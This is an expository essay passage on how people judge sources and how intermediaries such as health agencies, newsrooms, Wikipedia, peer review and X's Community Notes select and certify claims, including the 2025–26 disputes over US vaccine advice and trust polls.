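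Russell acknowledges that people also attack credibility cynically. In 2018, Donald Trump called an official investigation into Russian interference in American elections a "witch hunt". His lawyer Rudy Giuliani said on television that such claims were meant to influence public opinion, which would affect whether Congress impeached the president. Speakers are seldom so frank about their motives. Russell suspects that most attacks mix sincere distrust with a wish to win, which makes it hard to ban the cynical ones without losing the useful ones.

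### Voting by who is on which side

Sometimes voters need very little information about sources to vote much as they would if they had studied the issue. The political scientist Arthur Lupia reported the best-known evidence in "Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias" (1994). In November 1988, Californians voted on five complicated, competing ballot measures to reform insurance. Insurance companies, trial lawyers and consumer activists each backed different measures, and the campaigns were extremely expensive.

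Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. He asked them factual questions about the ballot measures and whether they knew which ones the insurance industry supported. Voters who knew little about the details but knew the industry's position voted much like the well-informed voters. Those who knew neither voted quite differently.

Many of these voters treated the industry's support for a measure as a reason to vote against it, so they were not deferring to the industry. Even an untrustworthy source can be informative if people know what it wants.

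Lupia did not choose at random who would learn the industry's position, so the voters who knew it may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their votes. The well-informed voters he compared them with could themselves have been wrong about which measure would serve them best. Insurance was also an unusually easy case, because most drivers had a fair idea of how insurers' aims differed from their own. With fluoride, no group's interests are so obviously opposed to voters'. Dentists support it against their own financial interest, so a voter who tried the Californians' method would not know what to make of their endorsement.

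Shortcuts may also help least the people who need them most. In mock elections reported in 2001, Richard Lau and David Redlawsk compared participants' votes with the ones they would have cast with full information. Relying on shortcuts generally made politically knowledgeable participants more likely to vote "correctly" in this sense, and the others less likely. Voters need to know something about politics to tell which endorsements are informative.

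A voter also has to know who is behind a measure. Sponsors of unpopular measures have good reason to use names like Citizens for Fair Insurance, and a voter who sees only the name may draw the wrong conclusion. The Californians could use their shortcut because someone had told them what the insurers supported.

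## What do institutional intermediaries contribute, and how do they fail?

Californians learned what the insurers supported mostly from reporters and rival campaigners. An institutional intermediary, such as a newsroom, can do six things for the people who rely on it. Its staff select the claims that deserve attention, check them, and certify those that pass with a name the public recognises. In doing so they stake its reputation, which gives them a reason to be careful. They also correct mistakes once they learn of them and translate results into advice people can use. Few institutions do all six, so a finding usually passes through several.

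### From a protein to a pharmacy

Respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) causes dangerous lung infections in babies and old people. In 2013, Jason McLellan, Barney Graham and colleagues described in *Science* the shape of a protein on the virus's surface before the virus enters a human cell, and drug companies used that shape to design vaccines. Pfizer gave its vaccine or a placebo to about 34,000 people aged 60 or over. At the first analysis, 33 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had developed a lung infection with at least two symptoms, so the vaccine seemed to prevent about two thirds of such illnesses.

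The *New England Journal of Medicine* published this result in April 2023, after its editors had chosen the study from many submissions and outside specialists had checked it for faults. These specialists generally judge a written report without seeing individual patients' records. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) do see the records, and the FDA licensed the vaccine at the end of May. A licence means that a product's benefits outweigh its risks for the people it is meant for, but a healthy 62-year-old cannot tell from it whether the vaccine is worth getting.

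That question went to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) explains that working groups review the evidence, and the committee then discusses it in public and votes, considering cost, fairness and what patients value as well as benefits and harms. In the RSV vaccine trials, a few participants had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, and few participants were very old or frail. In June 2023 the committee therefore advised people over 60 to decide with their doctors whether to get the vaccine. The CDC adopted the advice, reporters announced it, and pharmacists explained it to customers.

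A year later, with more data, the committee changed its advice, recommending the vaccine to everyone aged 75 or over but to people aged 60 to 74 only if they were at higher risk. In January 2025 the FDA required a warning about Guillain-Barré syndrome, after estimating about nine extra cases per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine.

A pensioner who accepts her pharmacist's advice knows almost none of this. Irzık and Kurtulmus explain in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science* how her trust can still be well placed. If a journalist has good grounds for trusting a scientist, and a reader has strong reason to think that the journalist chose carefully, the reader's trust in the scientist is warranted too. The same applies when a pharmacist trusts the CDC and a customer trusts the pharmacist. But the trust has to be warranted at every step. If five bodies merely pass a message along and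 each garbles it 5 per cent of the time, it arrives intact only 77 per cent of the time. The FDA and ACIP reviewed the evidence themselves instead of repeating what the journal had printed, so they could catch errors as well as add them.

### What delegation saves

Suppose a claim takes ten hours to check. If a million people each check it, they spend ten million hours. If one institution checks it and each person spends five minutes judging that institution, they spend about 83,000 hours. The institution could spend 10,000 hours checking, a thousand times what any one citizen would have spent, and the total would still be less than 1 per cent of the ten million hours.

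In "Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring" (1984), the economist Douglas Diamond used the same saving to explain why banks exist. A business borrows from many small lenders, who cannot see whether it is honest about its profits. If each of m lenders spends K on monitoring the business, they spend mK in total, and each is tempted to leave the job to the others. A bank can monitor the business once, for K, on behalf of all its depositors, but keeping the bank honest costs a further D. Delegating is therefore cheaper when K + D is less than mK.

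Diamond showed that depositors don't have to monitor the bank as closely as they would have monitored the business. The bank promises them a fixed return and suffers a penalty if it cannot pay, so they can simply see whether they get their money, without looking at the loans. If the bank lends to many businesses whose fortunes are unrelated, its total income is so predictable that a diligent bank will almost never fail to pay, and D becomes very small for each loan.

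When a body checks many claims, an auditor can use the number of mistakes to judge whether its staff were careful. Suppose careful staff get 10 per cent of claims wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would then have less than a one in a thousand chance of making more than 20 mistakes in 100 claims. An auditor who found 25 could conclude that the staff had been careless, even if each mistake looked excusable by itself.

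The comparison with banks fails in one important respect, because a resident who believes something false about fluoride may never find out, whereas a depositor notices when the bank doesn't pay. Somebody has to check the intermediaries, but by Downs's reasoning an ordinary voter has little reason to spend even five minutes doing so.

### What one shared error costs

When a body that everyone relies on makes a mistake, it misleads everyone at once. If a million people checked a claim separately and each had a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, about 300,000 would be wrong, but many others would disagree with them. If they all relied on a body that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, only 100,000 would be wrong on average, but everyone would be wrong about one claim in ten and nobody about the rest.

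Relying on the majority of several bodies reduces error. If three independent bodies are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, exactly two will be wrong 2.7 per cent of the time (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and all three 0.1 per cent of the time, so the majority will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Judging three bodies would take each of the million people 15 minutes, or 250,000 hours altogether, which is still a fortieth of the time they would need to check for themselves.

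How much a citizen gains by following the majority of three bodies depends on whether their errors are conditionally independent. If each body is wrong on 10 per cent of claims and they err independently, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three rely on the same faulty study for 5 per cent of claims, and the rest of their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 5.8 per cent of the time. Something like this happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Crisis Messaging Journeys* (Ammari, 2025) recounts that both the CDC and the World Health Organization were reluctant to acknowledge early findings that the virus spread through the air. A careful citizen who compared the two would have found that they agreed.

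Independent bodies also disagree in public. If three of them are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, they will disagree on 27 per cent of claims. The majority will be right in nine out of ten of those cases, but a listener who takes any disagreement to mean that nobody knows will not benefit from the majority's verdict.

### Why reputation only partly keeps intermediaries honest

A newspaper that prints falsehoods may lose readers, which gives its editors a reason to be accurate. Yet Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in "Media Bias and Reputation" (2006) that wanting to look accurate can make an outlet less honest. Readers usually cannot check a report, so they judge the outlet partly by whether the report fits what they already believe, much as listeners do in Bovens and Hartmann's model. An outlet can then protect its reputation by slanting its reports towards those beliefs.

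For example, suppose readers think a policy has a 60 per cent chance of working. They also believe that half of all outlets are excellent and always find out the truth, while the other half are ordinary and get it right 70 per cent of the time. An ordinary outlet finds evidence that the policy doesn't work. Given the outlet's accuracy and the readers' starting odds, the policy now has a 61 per cent chance of not working. If readers expect honest reporting, a report that the policy doesn't work would lower their estimate of the chance that the outlet is excellent from 50 to 47 per cent, while a report that it works would raise it to 53 per cent. The outlet's reputation would therefore benefit more from reporting that the policy works, even though the outlet thinks this is probably false.

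The incentive reverses if readers soon learn the truth. They would then give an outlet that turned out to be right a 59 per cent chance of being excellent, and one that turned out to be wrong no chance. On average, they would put that chance at 36 per cent after the honest report and 23 per cent after the slanted one. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expected less slant in reports about things readers can see for themselves, such as the weather and sports results, than in reports about a distant war. They also found that competition can reduce slant, because a rival may expose it. A health agency's claims about rare side effects, like reports about a distant war, are hard for readers to check for themselves.

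Certifiers who depend on fees have another reason to be less informative than they could be. Alessandro Lizzeri worked out an extreme case in "Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries" (1999). Suppose sellers know what their products are worth, but buyers know only that every value from $0 to $100 is equally likely. A monopoly certifier offers to test any product for a fee just under $50 and to announce only that it has done the test. Buyers assume that an untested product is worthless and offer $50, the average value, for any tested one, so every seller pays the fee. The certifier collects almost everything buyers spend, and buyers learn nothing about the quality of any product.

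If the monopoly certifier published exact values instead, only sellers whose products were worth more than the fee would pay. Its most profitable fee would still be $50, but only half the sellers would pay, halving its revenue. When some products are worse than useless, the monopolist will screen those out but still reveal nothing more. Competition can push certifiers into revealing everything. The model fits a commercial rating agency better than the CDC, which does not depend on fees from vaccine makers. Many real certifiers also have to follow disclosure rules. Still, the model suggests that a seal of approval can be universal and respected while giving people very little information.

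Individual experts can also sell the reputation of their whole profession. Sherman (2018), in *Commodified Attention, Commodified Speech, and the Rejection of Expertise*, points out that a company gains most from an endorsement when the expert looks independent, but paying the expert undermines that appearance. People discount an opinion if they know the company paid for it, so a secretly paid endorsement works only until someone exposes the payment. In one of her examples, before anyone had done the studies, the American Petroleum Institute told an oil company that $22 million of research on benzene would provide "strong scientific support for the lack of risk of leukemia".

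Individual experts have a weak incentive to protect public trust, because an expert who takes a fee keeps all of it, while colleagues share the damage when the public learns of it. Experts can also escape the penalty for being wrong. Sherman reports that the economists who were most wrong about the financial crisis have since been cited more often.

### American vaccine guidance in 2025 and 2026

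For decades, American parents could get much the same advice on childhood vaccines from the CDC and from their paediatrician. That changed after June 2025, when the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had long campaigned against vaccines, removed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee (ACIP) and chose replacements. Lee (2025) reported in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know* that in September the new panel advised against a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox in children under four. The panel also voted to weaken the recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines and, after a postponement, on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns.

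On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut its list of routine childhood vaccinations. According to KFF (2026), a health research organisation, this and other changes since October reduced the number of diseases covered from 17 to 11. Children could still get the other vaccines if they were at high risk or if their parents chose them after talking to a doctor. The American Academy of Pediatrics continued to recommend routine vaccination against 18 diseases.

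The Academy and other medical groups had sued the government. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that on 16 March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, held that Kennedy had ignored a law requiring such panels to be balanced and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving, suspended the January cut and set aside the new panel's votes. The government appealed only against the block on the appointees.

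On 10 August President Trump signed an executive order that revived several of the blocked changes. It also called for replacing the combined MMR vaccine with separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines, and for giving each childhood vaccine at its own appointment where possible. No such separate vaccines were available for American children. A spokesman said that more choice would lead more parents to vaccinate. Doctors replied that splitting the vaccine brings no benefit, and that children may catch a disease while waiting between appointments (Ungar, 2026, *Doctors say Trump's vaccine order will raise fears, cause confusion*).

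ACIP had still not met when an appeals court heard the case on 6 October. The government's lawyer blamed Murphy's order, saying a court might block any new members too. The court's chief judge complained that Murphy had not explained why he was entitled to block the previous members. In November the health department was still inviting nominations for the committee, due by 31 December.

The medical societies could supply a second opinion, and without one the public might not have known that anything was wrong. But they could not do all of ACIP's work. The committee's decisions help determine what insurers cover, and since 1993 it has decided which vaccines a federal programme buys for children who might otherwise go without. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, told colleagues that the societies lack the resources to replace it. Rochelle Walensky, who ran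 the CDC from 2021 to 2023, listed questions that the committee had left unanswered, including whether people over 75 need a second dose of RSV vaccine. IDSA Reporter, which published both comments, belongs to one of the groups that sued, but the government also says that the committee has stopped working, though it disagrees about who is at fault.

### Whom Americans believed

Two polls in early 2026 measured trust in the CDC. The table shows the percentage of American adults who trusted it.

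| Poll and question | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and de Beaumont, spring 2025: health recommendations | 77 | 92 | 77 | 63 |
| Harvard and de Beaumont, spring 2026: health recommendations | 50 | 34 | 47 | 67 |
| KFF, January 2026: information about vaccines | 47 | 55 | 46 | 43 |

Both polls found that about half the public trusts the CDC, but they differ on which party trusts it more. This may be partly because they asked different questions. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation's *One Year In* (2026) asked about recommendations to improve health in general, while KFF asked about reliable information on vaccines. A Republican could welcome the government's new dietary advice and still doubt what the CDC says about vaccines. The Harvard poll also began two months after KFF's, and three days after Murphy's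 ruling. Quoting only one of the polls could mislead readers about which party distrusts the agency.

Trust in state and local health departments held up better. In the Harvard poll, it fell from 80 to 66 per cent for state departments and from 82 to 70 per cent for local ones. Kennedy had predicted that the shorter vaccine list would "rebuild trust in public health". Among the half of adults who had heard about the change, KFF found that 53 per cent trusted federal health agencies less because of it and 14 per cent trusted them more.

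People trusted the older vaccines much more than they trusted the agency. In January, 81 per cent thought the MMR vaccine was safe for children, and 82 per cent thought the same of the polio vaccine. In October, KFF still found high confidence in long-standing vaccines in both parties. But about half of parents wrongly thought it was healthier to space vaccines out, as the president's order recommended. The poll cannot show that the order persuaded them, because doubts about vaccines were already widespread. In June, KFF had found that 66 per cent of adults had heard the false claim that MMR vaccines have been proved to cause autism. In a second October report, KFF found that confidence in the safety of COVID-19 vaccines during pregnancy had fallen.

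Gallup's latest polling figures, reported on 24 November in *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026), show that more than seven in ten Americans support childhood vaccination. Support was still lower than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans. Parents' actions may differ from what they tell pollsters. Exemptions from kindergarten vaccination had already reached a record high in the 2024–25 school year, before Kennedy replaced the panel.

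### Scientists and the news media

Trust in the CDC has fallen, but people in many countries still trust scientists. Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 2022 and 2023 for "Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries" (2025). Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Country averages ranged from 3.05 in Albania to 4.30 in Egypt, all above the midpoint. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in October 2024 that 76 per cent of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, down from 87 per cent in April 2020.

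News organisations are trusted much less, and trust in them varies more between countries. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, an average of 40 per cent of people across 48 countries and territories said they trusted most news most of the time. The figure was 67 per cent in Finland, 35 in Britain, 30 in the United States, and 22 in both Greece and Hungary. Gallup has asked Americans since the 1970s whether they trust the mass media to report fully, accurately and fairly. The share who do has fallen from about 70 per cent then to 28 per cent in September 2025, when it was 51 per cent among Democrats and 8 per cent among Republicans.

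These surveys use different questions and scales, so they cannot show exactly how much more people trust scientists than reporters. They also measure credibility, not trustworthiness.

### Mistake or response to conduct?

Irzık and Kurtulmus, like Lackey, count trust as well placed only if the source deserves it and people have good reasons to give it. Withdrawing trust is therefore a mistake if the source still deserves it and the available evidence shows that it does, but sensible if the source has become less trustworthy and people can tell.

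The recent fall in trust in the CDC seems to be largely a response to conduct. In surveys by Harvard and its partners, trust stayed between 74 and 78 per cent from 2022 to 2025 and fell only after the government replaced the advisers and changed the advice. In the 2026 poll, 68 per cent were concerned that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on recommendations. Murphy's ruling suggests that this concern had some basis.

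Party loyalty clearly also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. If people trusted whichever agencies their own party ran, Republicans' trust should have risen about as much as Democrats' fell. Instead, it rose by 4 points, while Democrats' trust fell by 58 and independents' by 30. The fall in trust in state and local departments is harder to justify, since Kennedy does not run them. But they rely on the CDC for much of their guidance, so a cautious person might reasonably trust them a little less.

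Republicans had lost trust earlier. In 2020, 90 per cent of them trusted the CDC, according to KFF. The agency first advised people against wearing masks, then reversed its advice that April, and later tied it to local infection rates. Ammari, who collected 275,124 tweets to or about the CDC, describes how users kept its old statements as "receipts" and used them to attack its current advice. People had good reason to trust the agency less because of its slowness about airborne spread. But part of an intermediary's job is to change its advice when the evidence changes. If the public punishes every correction as an admission of incompetence, officials will learn to make fewer. The CDC might have lost less trust if it had said at the start how uncertain its advice was.

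Sherman thinks that public distrust of experts in general is partly earned. Purdue Pharma, for example, paid doctors who were willing to say that its painkiller OxyContin was not addictive, while the company had growing evidence that it was. She argues that the many cases like this have damaged the reputation of experts as a whole. Her examples make this plausible, but they don't show how much of the decline in trust recorded by polls is due to such cases.

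People can apply even earned distrust too widely. Someone who remembers OxyContin has good reason to ask who is paying a doctor who recommends a new painkiller. But that memory is poor evidence against a paediatrician who recommends a measles vaccine that doctors have used for decades and researchers in many countries have tested.

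## What happens when the intermediaries are removed?

People who no longer trust journals, newsrooms or health agencies can increasingly do without them. A researcher can post a paper online without asking an editor, and a commentator can reach a large audience without working for a newspaper. This is disintermediation: claims reach the public directly because someone has removed or bypassed the institutions in between. Supporters hope that people will then judge claims for themselves. Critics have an argument that they won't:

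1. On most public questions, most people judge a claim largely by its source.
2. Institutions supply many of the signals they use, such as a newspaper's name or the label "peer-reviewed".
3. Removing an institution removes its signals, but gives nobody the training or time to judge the content.
4. So people turn to other cues, such as how popular a claim is, how easy it is to read, and whether their own side believes it.

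Experiments support the first premise mainly for people who have few details or arguments to go on, though most voters may be in that position. The argument also does not show that removing intermediaries is harmful, because the new cues might be as good as the old ones. For example, popularity is excellent evidence when the people who believe a claim have each checked it separately. Sometimes an institution seems to have gone, but somebody else is doing its work.

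### Blogs

In 2005 the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued that blogs correct errors better than newspapers do. Thousands of bloggers are specialists, their readers add comments, and a correction spreads almost at once, whereas a newspaper may take weeks to print one. Posner compared blogs to markets, which Friedrich Hayek argued pool what millions of people know without anyone being in charge.

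Goldman replied in *The Social Epistemology of Blogging* (2008) that bloggers deserved only part of the credit, because they caught errors with the help of reporting that newspapers had paid for. Posner himself had called them free riders who might eventually make that reporting unaffordable. Goldman also worried that bloggers can publish anything and leave the screening to readers, whereas editors and fact-checkers stop some false stories before anyone reads them. He said on the radio programme *The Philosopher's Zone* that he was worried only that blogs might replace the conventional media.

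David Coady defended blogs in "An Epistemic Defence of the Blogosphere" (2011). He pointed out that editors stop truths as well as falsehoods and argued that readers can filter for themselves.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible stories, 600 of them true. Newspaper editors publish 90 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones, while readers believe 70 per cent of the true stories they see and 50 per cent of the false ones. People who read only newspapers see 620 stories and end up with 378 true beliefs and 40 false ones. People who read only blogs, which have no editors, see all 1,000 and end up with 420 true beliefs and 200 false ones, or 42 more true beliefs and 160 more false ones than newspaper readers.

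That exchange could still be worthwhile, because one of the 42 might be that a government lied to start a war. Readers can reject a false story that editors let through, but they can do nothing about a true one that editors stopped. Coady's case is therefore strongest where all the editors share a bias and weakest where readers filter badly, like the Americans who looked up false articles online and came to believe them. The best arrangement in the example has bloggers publishing the truths that editors stopped and newspapers still paying for reporting, but Goldman feared that this would not last.

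Blog readers still judge sources, but they judge writers one at a time. *Misinformation Is No Excuse for Failing Institutions* (2025), itself a blog post, describes how readers of Substack, a newsletter platform, have to assess each author where they once relied on an editorial policy. Authors there build reputations by word of mouth among people who care about a subject. This can work well for an enthusiast, but someone who follows 20 writers has 20 reputations to assess instead of one newspaper's.

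In *When Citizens Don't Know Whom to Believe*, Klijnman (2023) argues that a widespread failure to monitor who deserves belief, termed "public credibility dysfunction", makes even true political beliefs unreliable and unsafe. A belief is unsafe if it could easily have been false. Suppose the resident reads on an unknown blog that fluoridation saves a quarter of a tooth per child. The figure is right, but if the blogger had typed two and a half teeth by mistake, nobody would have corrected it and she would have believed that too.

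### Wikipedia

Wikipedia still relies on experts, even though its editors need no credentials and can work under invented names. Its rules forbid original research, so an editor may not add her own analysis of raw data and has to cite a reliable published analysis instead. As *Misinformation Is No Excuse for Failing Institutions* points out, this means Wikipedia can only be as good as the newsrooms, journals and agencies its editors cite.

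The philosopher Don Fallis argued in "Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia" (2008) that people should compare the site with whatever they would otherwise have used. Reliability aside, a source can be better because it contains more truths, delivers them faster, or reaches more people, and Wikipedia does very well on all three. It was not far behind *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on reliability either. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked specialists to check 42 science articles, and they found about four errors per Wikipedia article and three per *Britannica* article, though *Britannica*'s publisher disputed the method.

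Wikipedia's readers mostly leave the judging of sources to its editors, who argue at length about which outlets to trust and sometimes settle the matter for everyone. In 2017, for example, editors of the English version decided that the *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, was generally unreliable. A reader who has never heard of the paper benefits from that decision without knowing about it. So Wikipedia is itself an intermediary that selects and certifies claims, although its editors are volunteers whose authority comes from following rules instead of holding degrees.

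Anderson used Wikipedia to find evidence of a consensus on climate change, but that evidence came from academies and journals. Because Wikipedia depends on such institutions, it is vulnerable when they fail or disagree. For example, the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics now make different recommendations about which vaccines American children should have. An editor can report both, but she cannot use Wikipedia's requirement for published sources to determine which is right.

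### Publishing before review

Peer review became central to science only around the middle of the twentieth century. When Albert Einstein received his first reviewer's report in 1936, he complained that he had sent his paper for publication, not review.

Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, propose that journals stop reviewing papers before publication. Scientists would post a paper online when they thought it ready, and could post improved versions after colleagues commented. Journals would then review the posted papers and collect the ones they approved. Parts of mathematics and physics already work roughly this way.

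They judge a system by how much knowledge it produces and how quickly. Other scientists could use a result without waiting months for reviewers, and researchers could decide for themselves how much time to spend on reviewing. Universities would also save money. A 2008 report estimated that publishing and distributing a journal article cost about £4,000, while a later estimate for one large online archive was $10.

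Heesen and Bright argue that science would lose little in return, because reviewers are poor at the job. At one leading medical journal, reviewers agreed about what to do with a manuscript barely more often than chance would predict. Reviewers seldom detect fraud, since they read a paper without repeating the experiment. Prestigious journals retract more papers than other journals do, and the papers they publish do not appear to use sounder methods. Heesen and Bright accept that reviewers may instead disagree because one cares about originality and the other about statistics, but they know of no direct evidence for this.

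They also say that almost anything can pass peer review eventually. Suppose reviewers accept 60 per cent of sound papers and 40 per cent of unsound ones. A sound paper is then 1.5 times as likely as an unsound one to be accepted by the first journal its author tries. If authors can make up to five independent attempts, 99 per cent of sound papers and 92 per cent of unsound ones are accepted somewhere, and the ratio falls to 1.07. A reporter therefore learns almost nothing about a paper's soundness from the fact that it passed peer review, but learns more from knowing that the journal rejects most unsound papers and was the author's first choice.

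Darrell Rowbottom argued in *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* (2022) that Heesen and Bright had not accounted for the burden of changing to the new system, had overlooked ways review before publication may prevent bias, and had ignored the drawbacks of many more papers in circulation.

The extra papers would be a particular problem for outsiders. Heesen and Bright concede that peer review gives journalists, officials and scientists in other fields a useful guarantee that at least one fairly disinterested expert thought the paper worth publishing. They reply that people overrate this guarantee, and that a journal's approval would mean more if it came months or years later, after the whole field had responded. They seem right about the later approval, but reporters cover a paper when it is new, and in an epidemic officials may have to act on it the same week. Outsiders may not even notice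 that the guarantee is missing. An opinion piece in The Scholarly Kitchen (2025), a blog about academic publishing, complains that sites for unreviewed papers look like dependable journals.

In a shorter essay, Bright and Heesen describe what might guide outsiders instead. Scientists would vote on papers, as Reddit users vote on posts, and popular papers would be easier to find. Readers could also choose to see only the scores from "certified experts", such as people with a doctorate in the field. Their system would replace the journal's name with two other source cues, popularity and credentials.

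Voters may copy one another, however. In "Social Influence Bias" (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news website one extra positive vote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32 per cent more likely to vote for those comments, and their final scores were 25 per cent higher on average. Scientists might be less swayed by earlier votes than people commenting on the news. They could also vote before seeing the score, which would remove much of the problem.

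Desmond (2024), in *Gatekeeping should be conserved in the open science era*, thinks that no reform could make scientists stop using such cues. He estimates that almost 9,000 new articles appear each day, so scientists have to decide what to read before they know what it says, and they do this partly by prestige. Without editors, prestige would depend on something else, such as how many people had cited a paper or where it appeared in a search. Citation counts favour people who are already well known, and whoever designs the search engine becomes a gatekeeper too. Heesen and Bright do not deny that famous authors might attract even more attention under their plan. They answer that reviewers may already favour the famous, and that nobody has measured which system favours them more.

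### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, comes closer to taking the source out of the decision. Contributors write short notes, under aliases, to add context to misleading posts. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and a computer program uses the ratings to decide whether everyone sees it. The program looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, a method called bridging. It predicts each rating with the formula

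rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n).

μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is the generosity of rater u, and i_n is the helpfulness of note n. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) these have the plainer names of general mood, contributor friendliness and note helpfulness. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the program works out from the pattern of ratings without asking anyone's politics. Their product is positive if rater and note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.

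The program counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and looks for the values that best fit all the ratings. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the main conditions for showing a note: i_n must be at least 0.40, and f_n must be between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose the baseline is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (so i_u is 0), and viewpoints are −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Ninety people on the left and ten on the right rate a note that mocks a conservative politician. Everyone on the left finds it helpful and nobody on the right does, so the program has to satisfy

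0.2 + i_n − f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0.

The solution is i_n = 0.3 and f_n = −0.5. The note fails both conditions, although 90 per cent of its raters found it helpful. Another note corrects a figure in a post, and 70 per cent of raters on each side find it helpful. Its average rating is therefore 0.7 on both sides, which gives f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.5. This note passes with less overall support than the first because its support comes from both sides.

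The example leaves out a penalty that holds i_n down until enough people have rated the note. By Laprevotte's calculation, the penalty has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If r is the score that a note's ratings point to, and k is the number of ratings, then

i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97).

For the note that corrects a figure, r is 0.5. Its score is 0.26 after 10 ratings, and it needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Many notes never get that many. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that met every other condition but fell short on i_n. For a third of them, the ratings pointed to a passing score, but there were too few. Whether a note passes therefore depends partly on how many people see the post.

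Bridging applies the logic of Goldman's proof about leaders and followers. People in one political camp are likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement between opposed camps is usually better evidence than the same number of votes from one camp. But raters judge whether a note is helpful, not whether it is true. The program will show a false note that both sides find helpful and hide a true one that one side rejects. For example, a note saying that the planet is warming would have been much less likely to be shown in 2008 than in 1998, because the American parties had divided over the issue by then.

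X also uses only one scale of viewpoints. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), this is to avoid overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in the ratings for real ones. But some disputes do not follow the main political divide. If opponents of fluoridation were spread evenly along the scale, the program could treat their agreement with one another as agreement between opposed camps.

Source judgment returns when the programme assesses its raters. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme in several languages, explains that newcomers can rate notes but cannot write them until they have helped five notes reach a verdict of helpful or not helpful. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) adds that contributors may lose standing if they rate a note helpful and the final verdict is not helpful. These rules reward a track record, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence. But the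 record measures how often a contributor agreed with the outcome rather than how often she was right, so it gives her some reason to rate as she expects others to.

### How well the notes work

Published notes seem to be accurate, at least on one medical topic. Doctors and other specialists who checked notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97 per cent entirely accurate, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Miller and colleagues work on the programme, but other researchers did the check. In another study they cite, people trusted fact-checks more when a note explained what was wrong with a post than when a general warning called it misleading. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people judge only by source, since the notes were anonymous and the explanation increased trust.

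The notes do not entirely replace professional fact-checkers, because the volunteers who write them use fact-checkers' work. Nadav Borenstein and colleagues found that notes on misleading claims with a documented history were twice as likely to cite fact-checking sources as other sources. Other researchers found that volunteers are faster than professionals but tend to build on the professionals' work when a false claim is common.

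Laprevotte reports that X shows only 9 per cent of proposed Community Notes, and that these appear on average 26 hours after the post. Professional fact-checks can be even slower. During the 2022 American midterm elections, the median fact-check appeared four days after the false story.

Posts spread much less after a note appears. One study found that reposts fell by 46 per cent once a post had a note, and another that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent on average. But about 80 per cent of a post's engagement has usually happened before the note arrives, so a note that halves the rest prevents only a tenth of the total. And 91 per cent of posts for which somebody proposes a note never get one, so across all such posts, notes would prevent about 1 per cent of engagement. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different studies, but it helps explain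 why researchers found that introducing the programme did little to reduce overall engagement with misinformation.

Showing more notes sooner would help, but every such change risks manipulation. Simulations suggest that a coordinated group of 5 to 20 per cent of raters can suppress helpful notes. Laprevotte proposes to show any note whose ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes that X showed in the past. Adding his rule to the present system would have published 39 per cent more notes. In his tests, a single established account could suppress 24.4 per cent of the notes it targeted under the present system and 5.6 per cent under his rule. But five accounts working together could get 17.7 per cent of their chosen notes published under his rule, up from 4 per cent.

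### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outsiders run AI programs that propose Community Notes. Human contributors still rate the notes, and they see a label on those written by AI. By September 2026 the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86 per cent, according to Miller and colleagues. The largest program, Community Writer, comes from SpaceXAI, the company that runs Community Notes. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown. Of the posts that received a note, 42 per cent had proposals only from AI and 30 per cent had proposals only from humans.

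In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes that their AI program published over three months with 1,332 notes that people had written about the same posts. More than 42,000 contributors rated the notes. Raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI's notes and thought them less opinionated and better sourced. Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label lowers belief in bare headlines, but here the label did not stop raters from preferring notes with an explanation and links they could follow.

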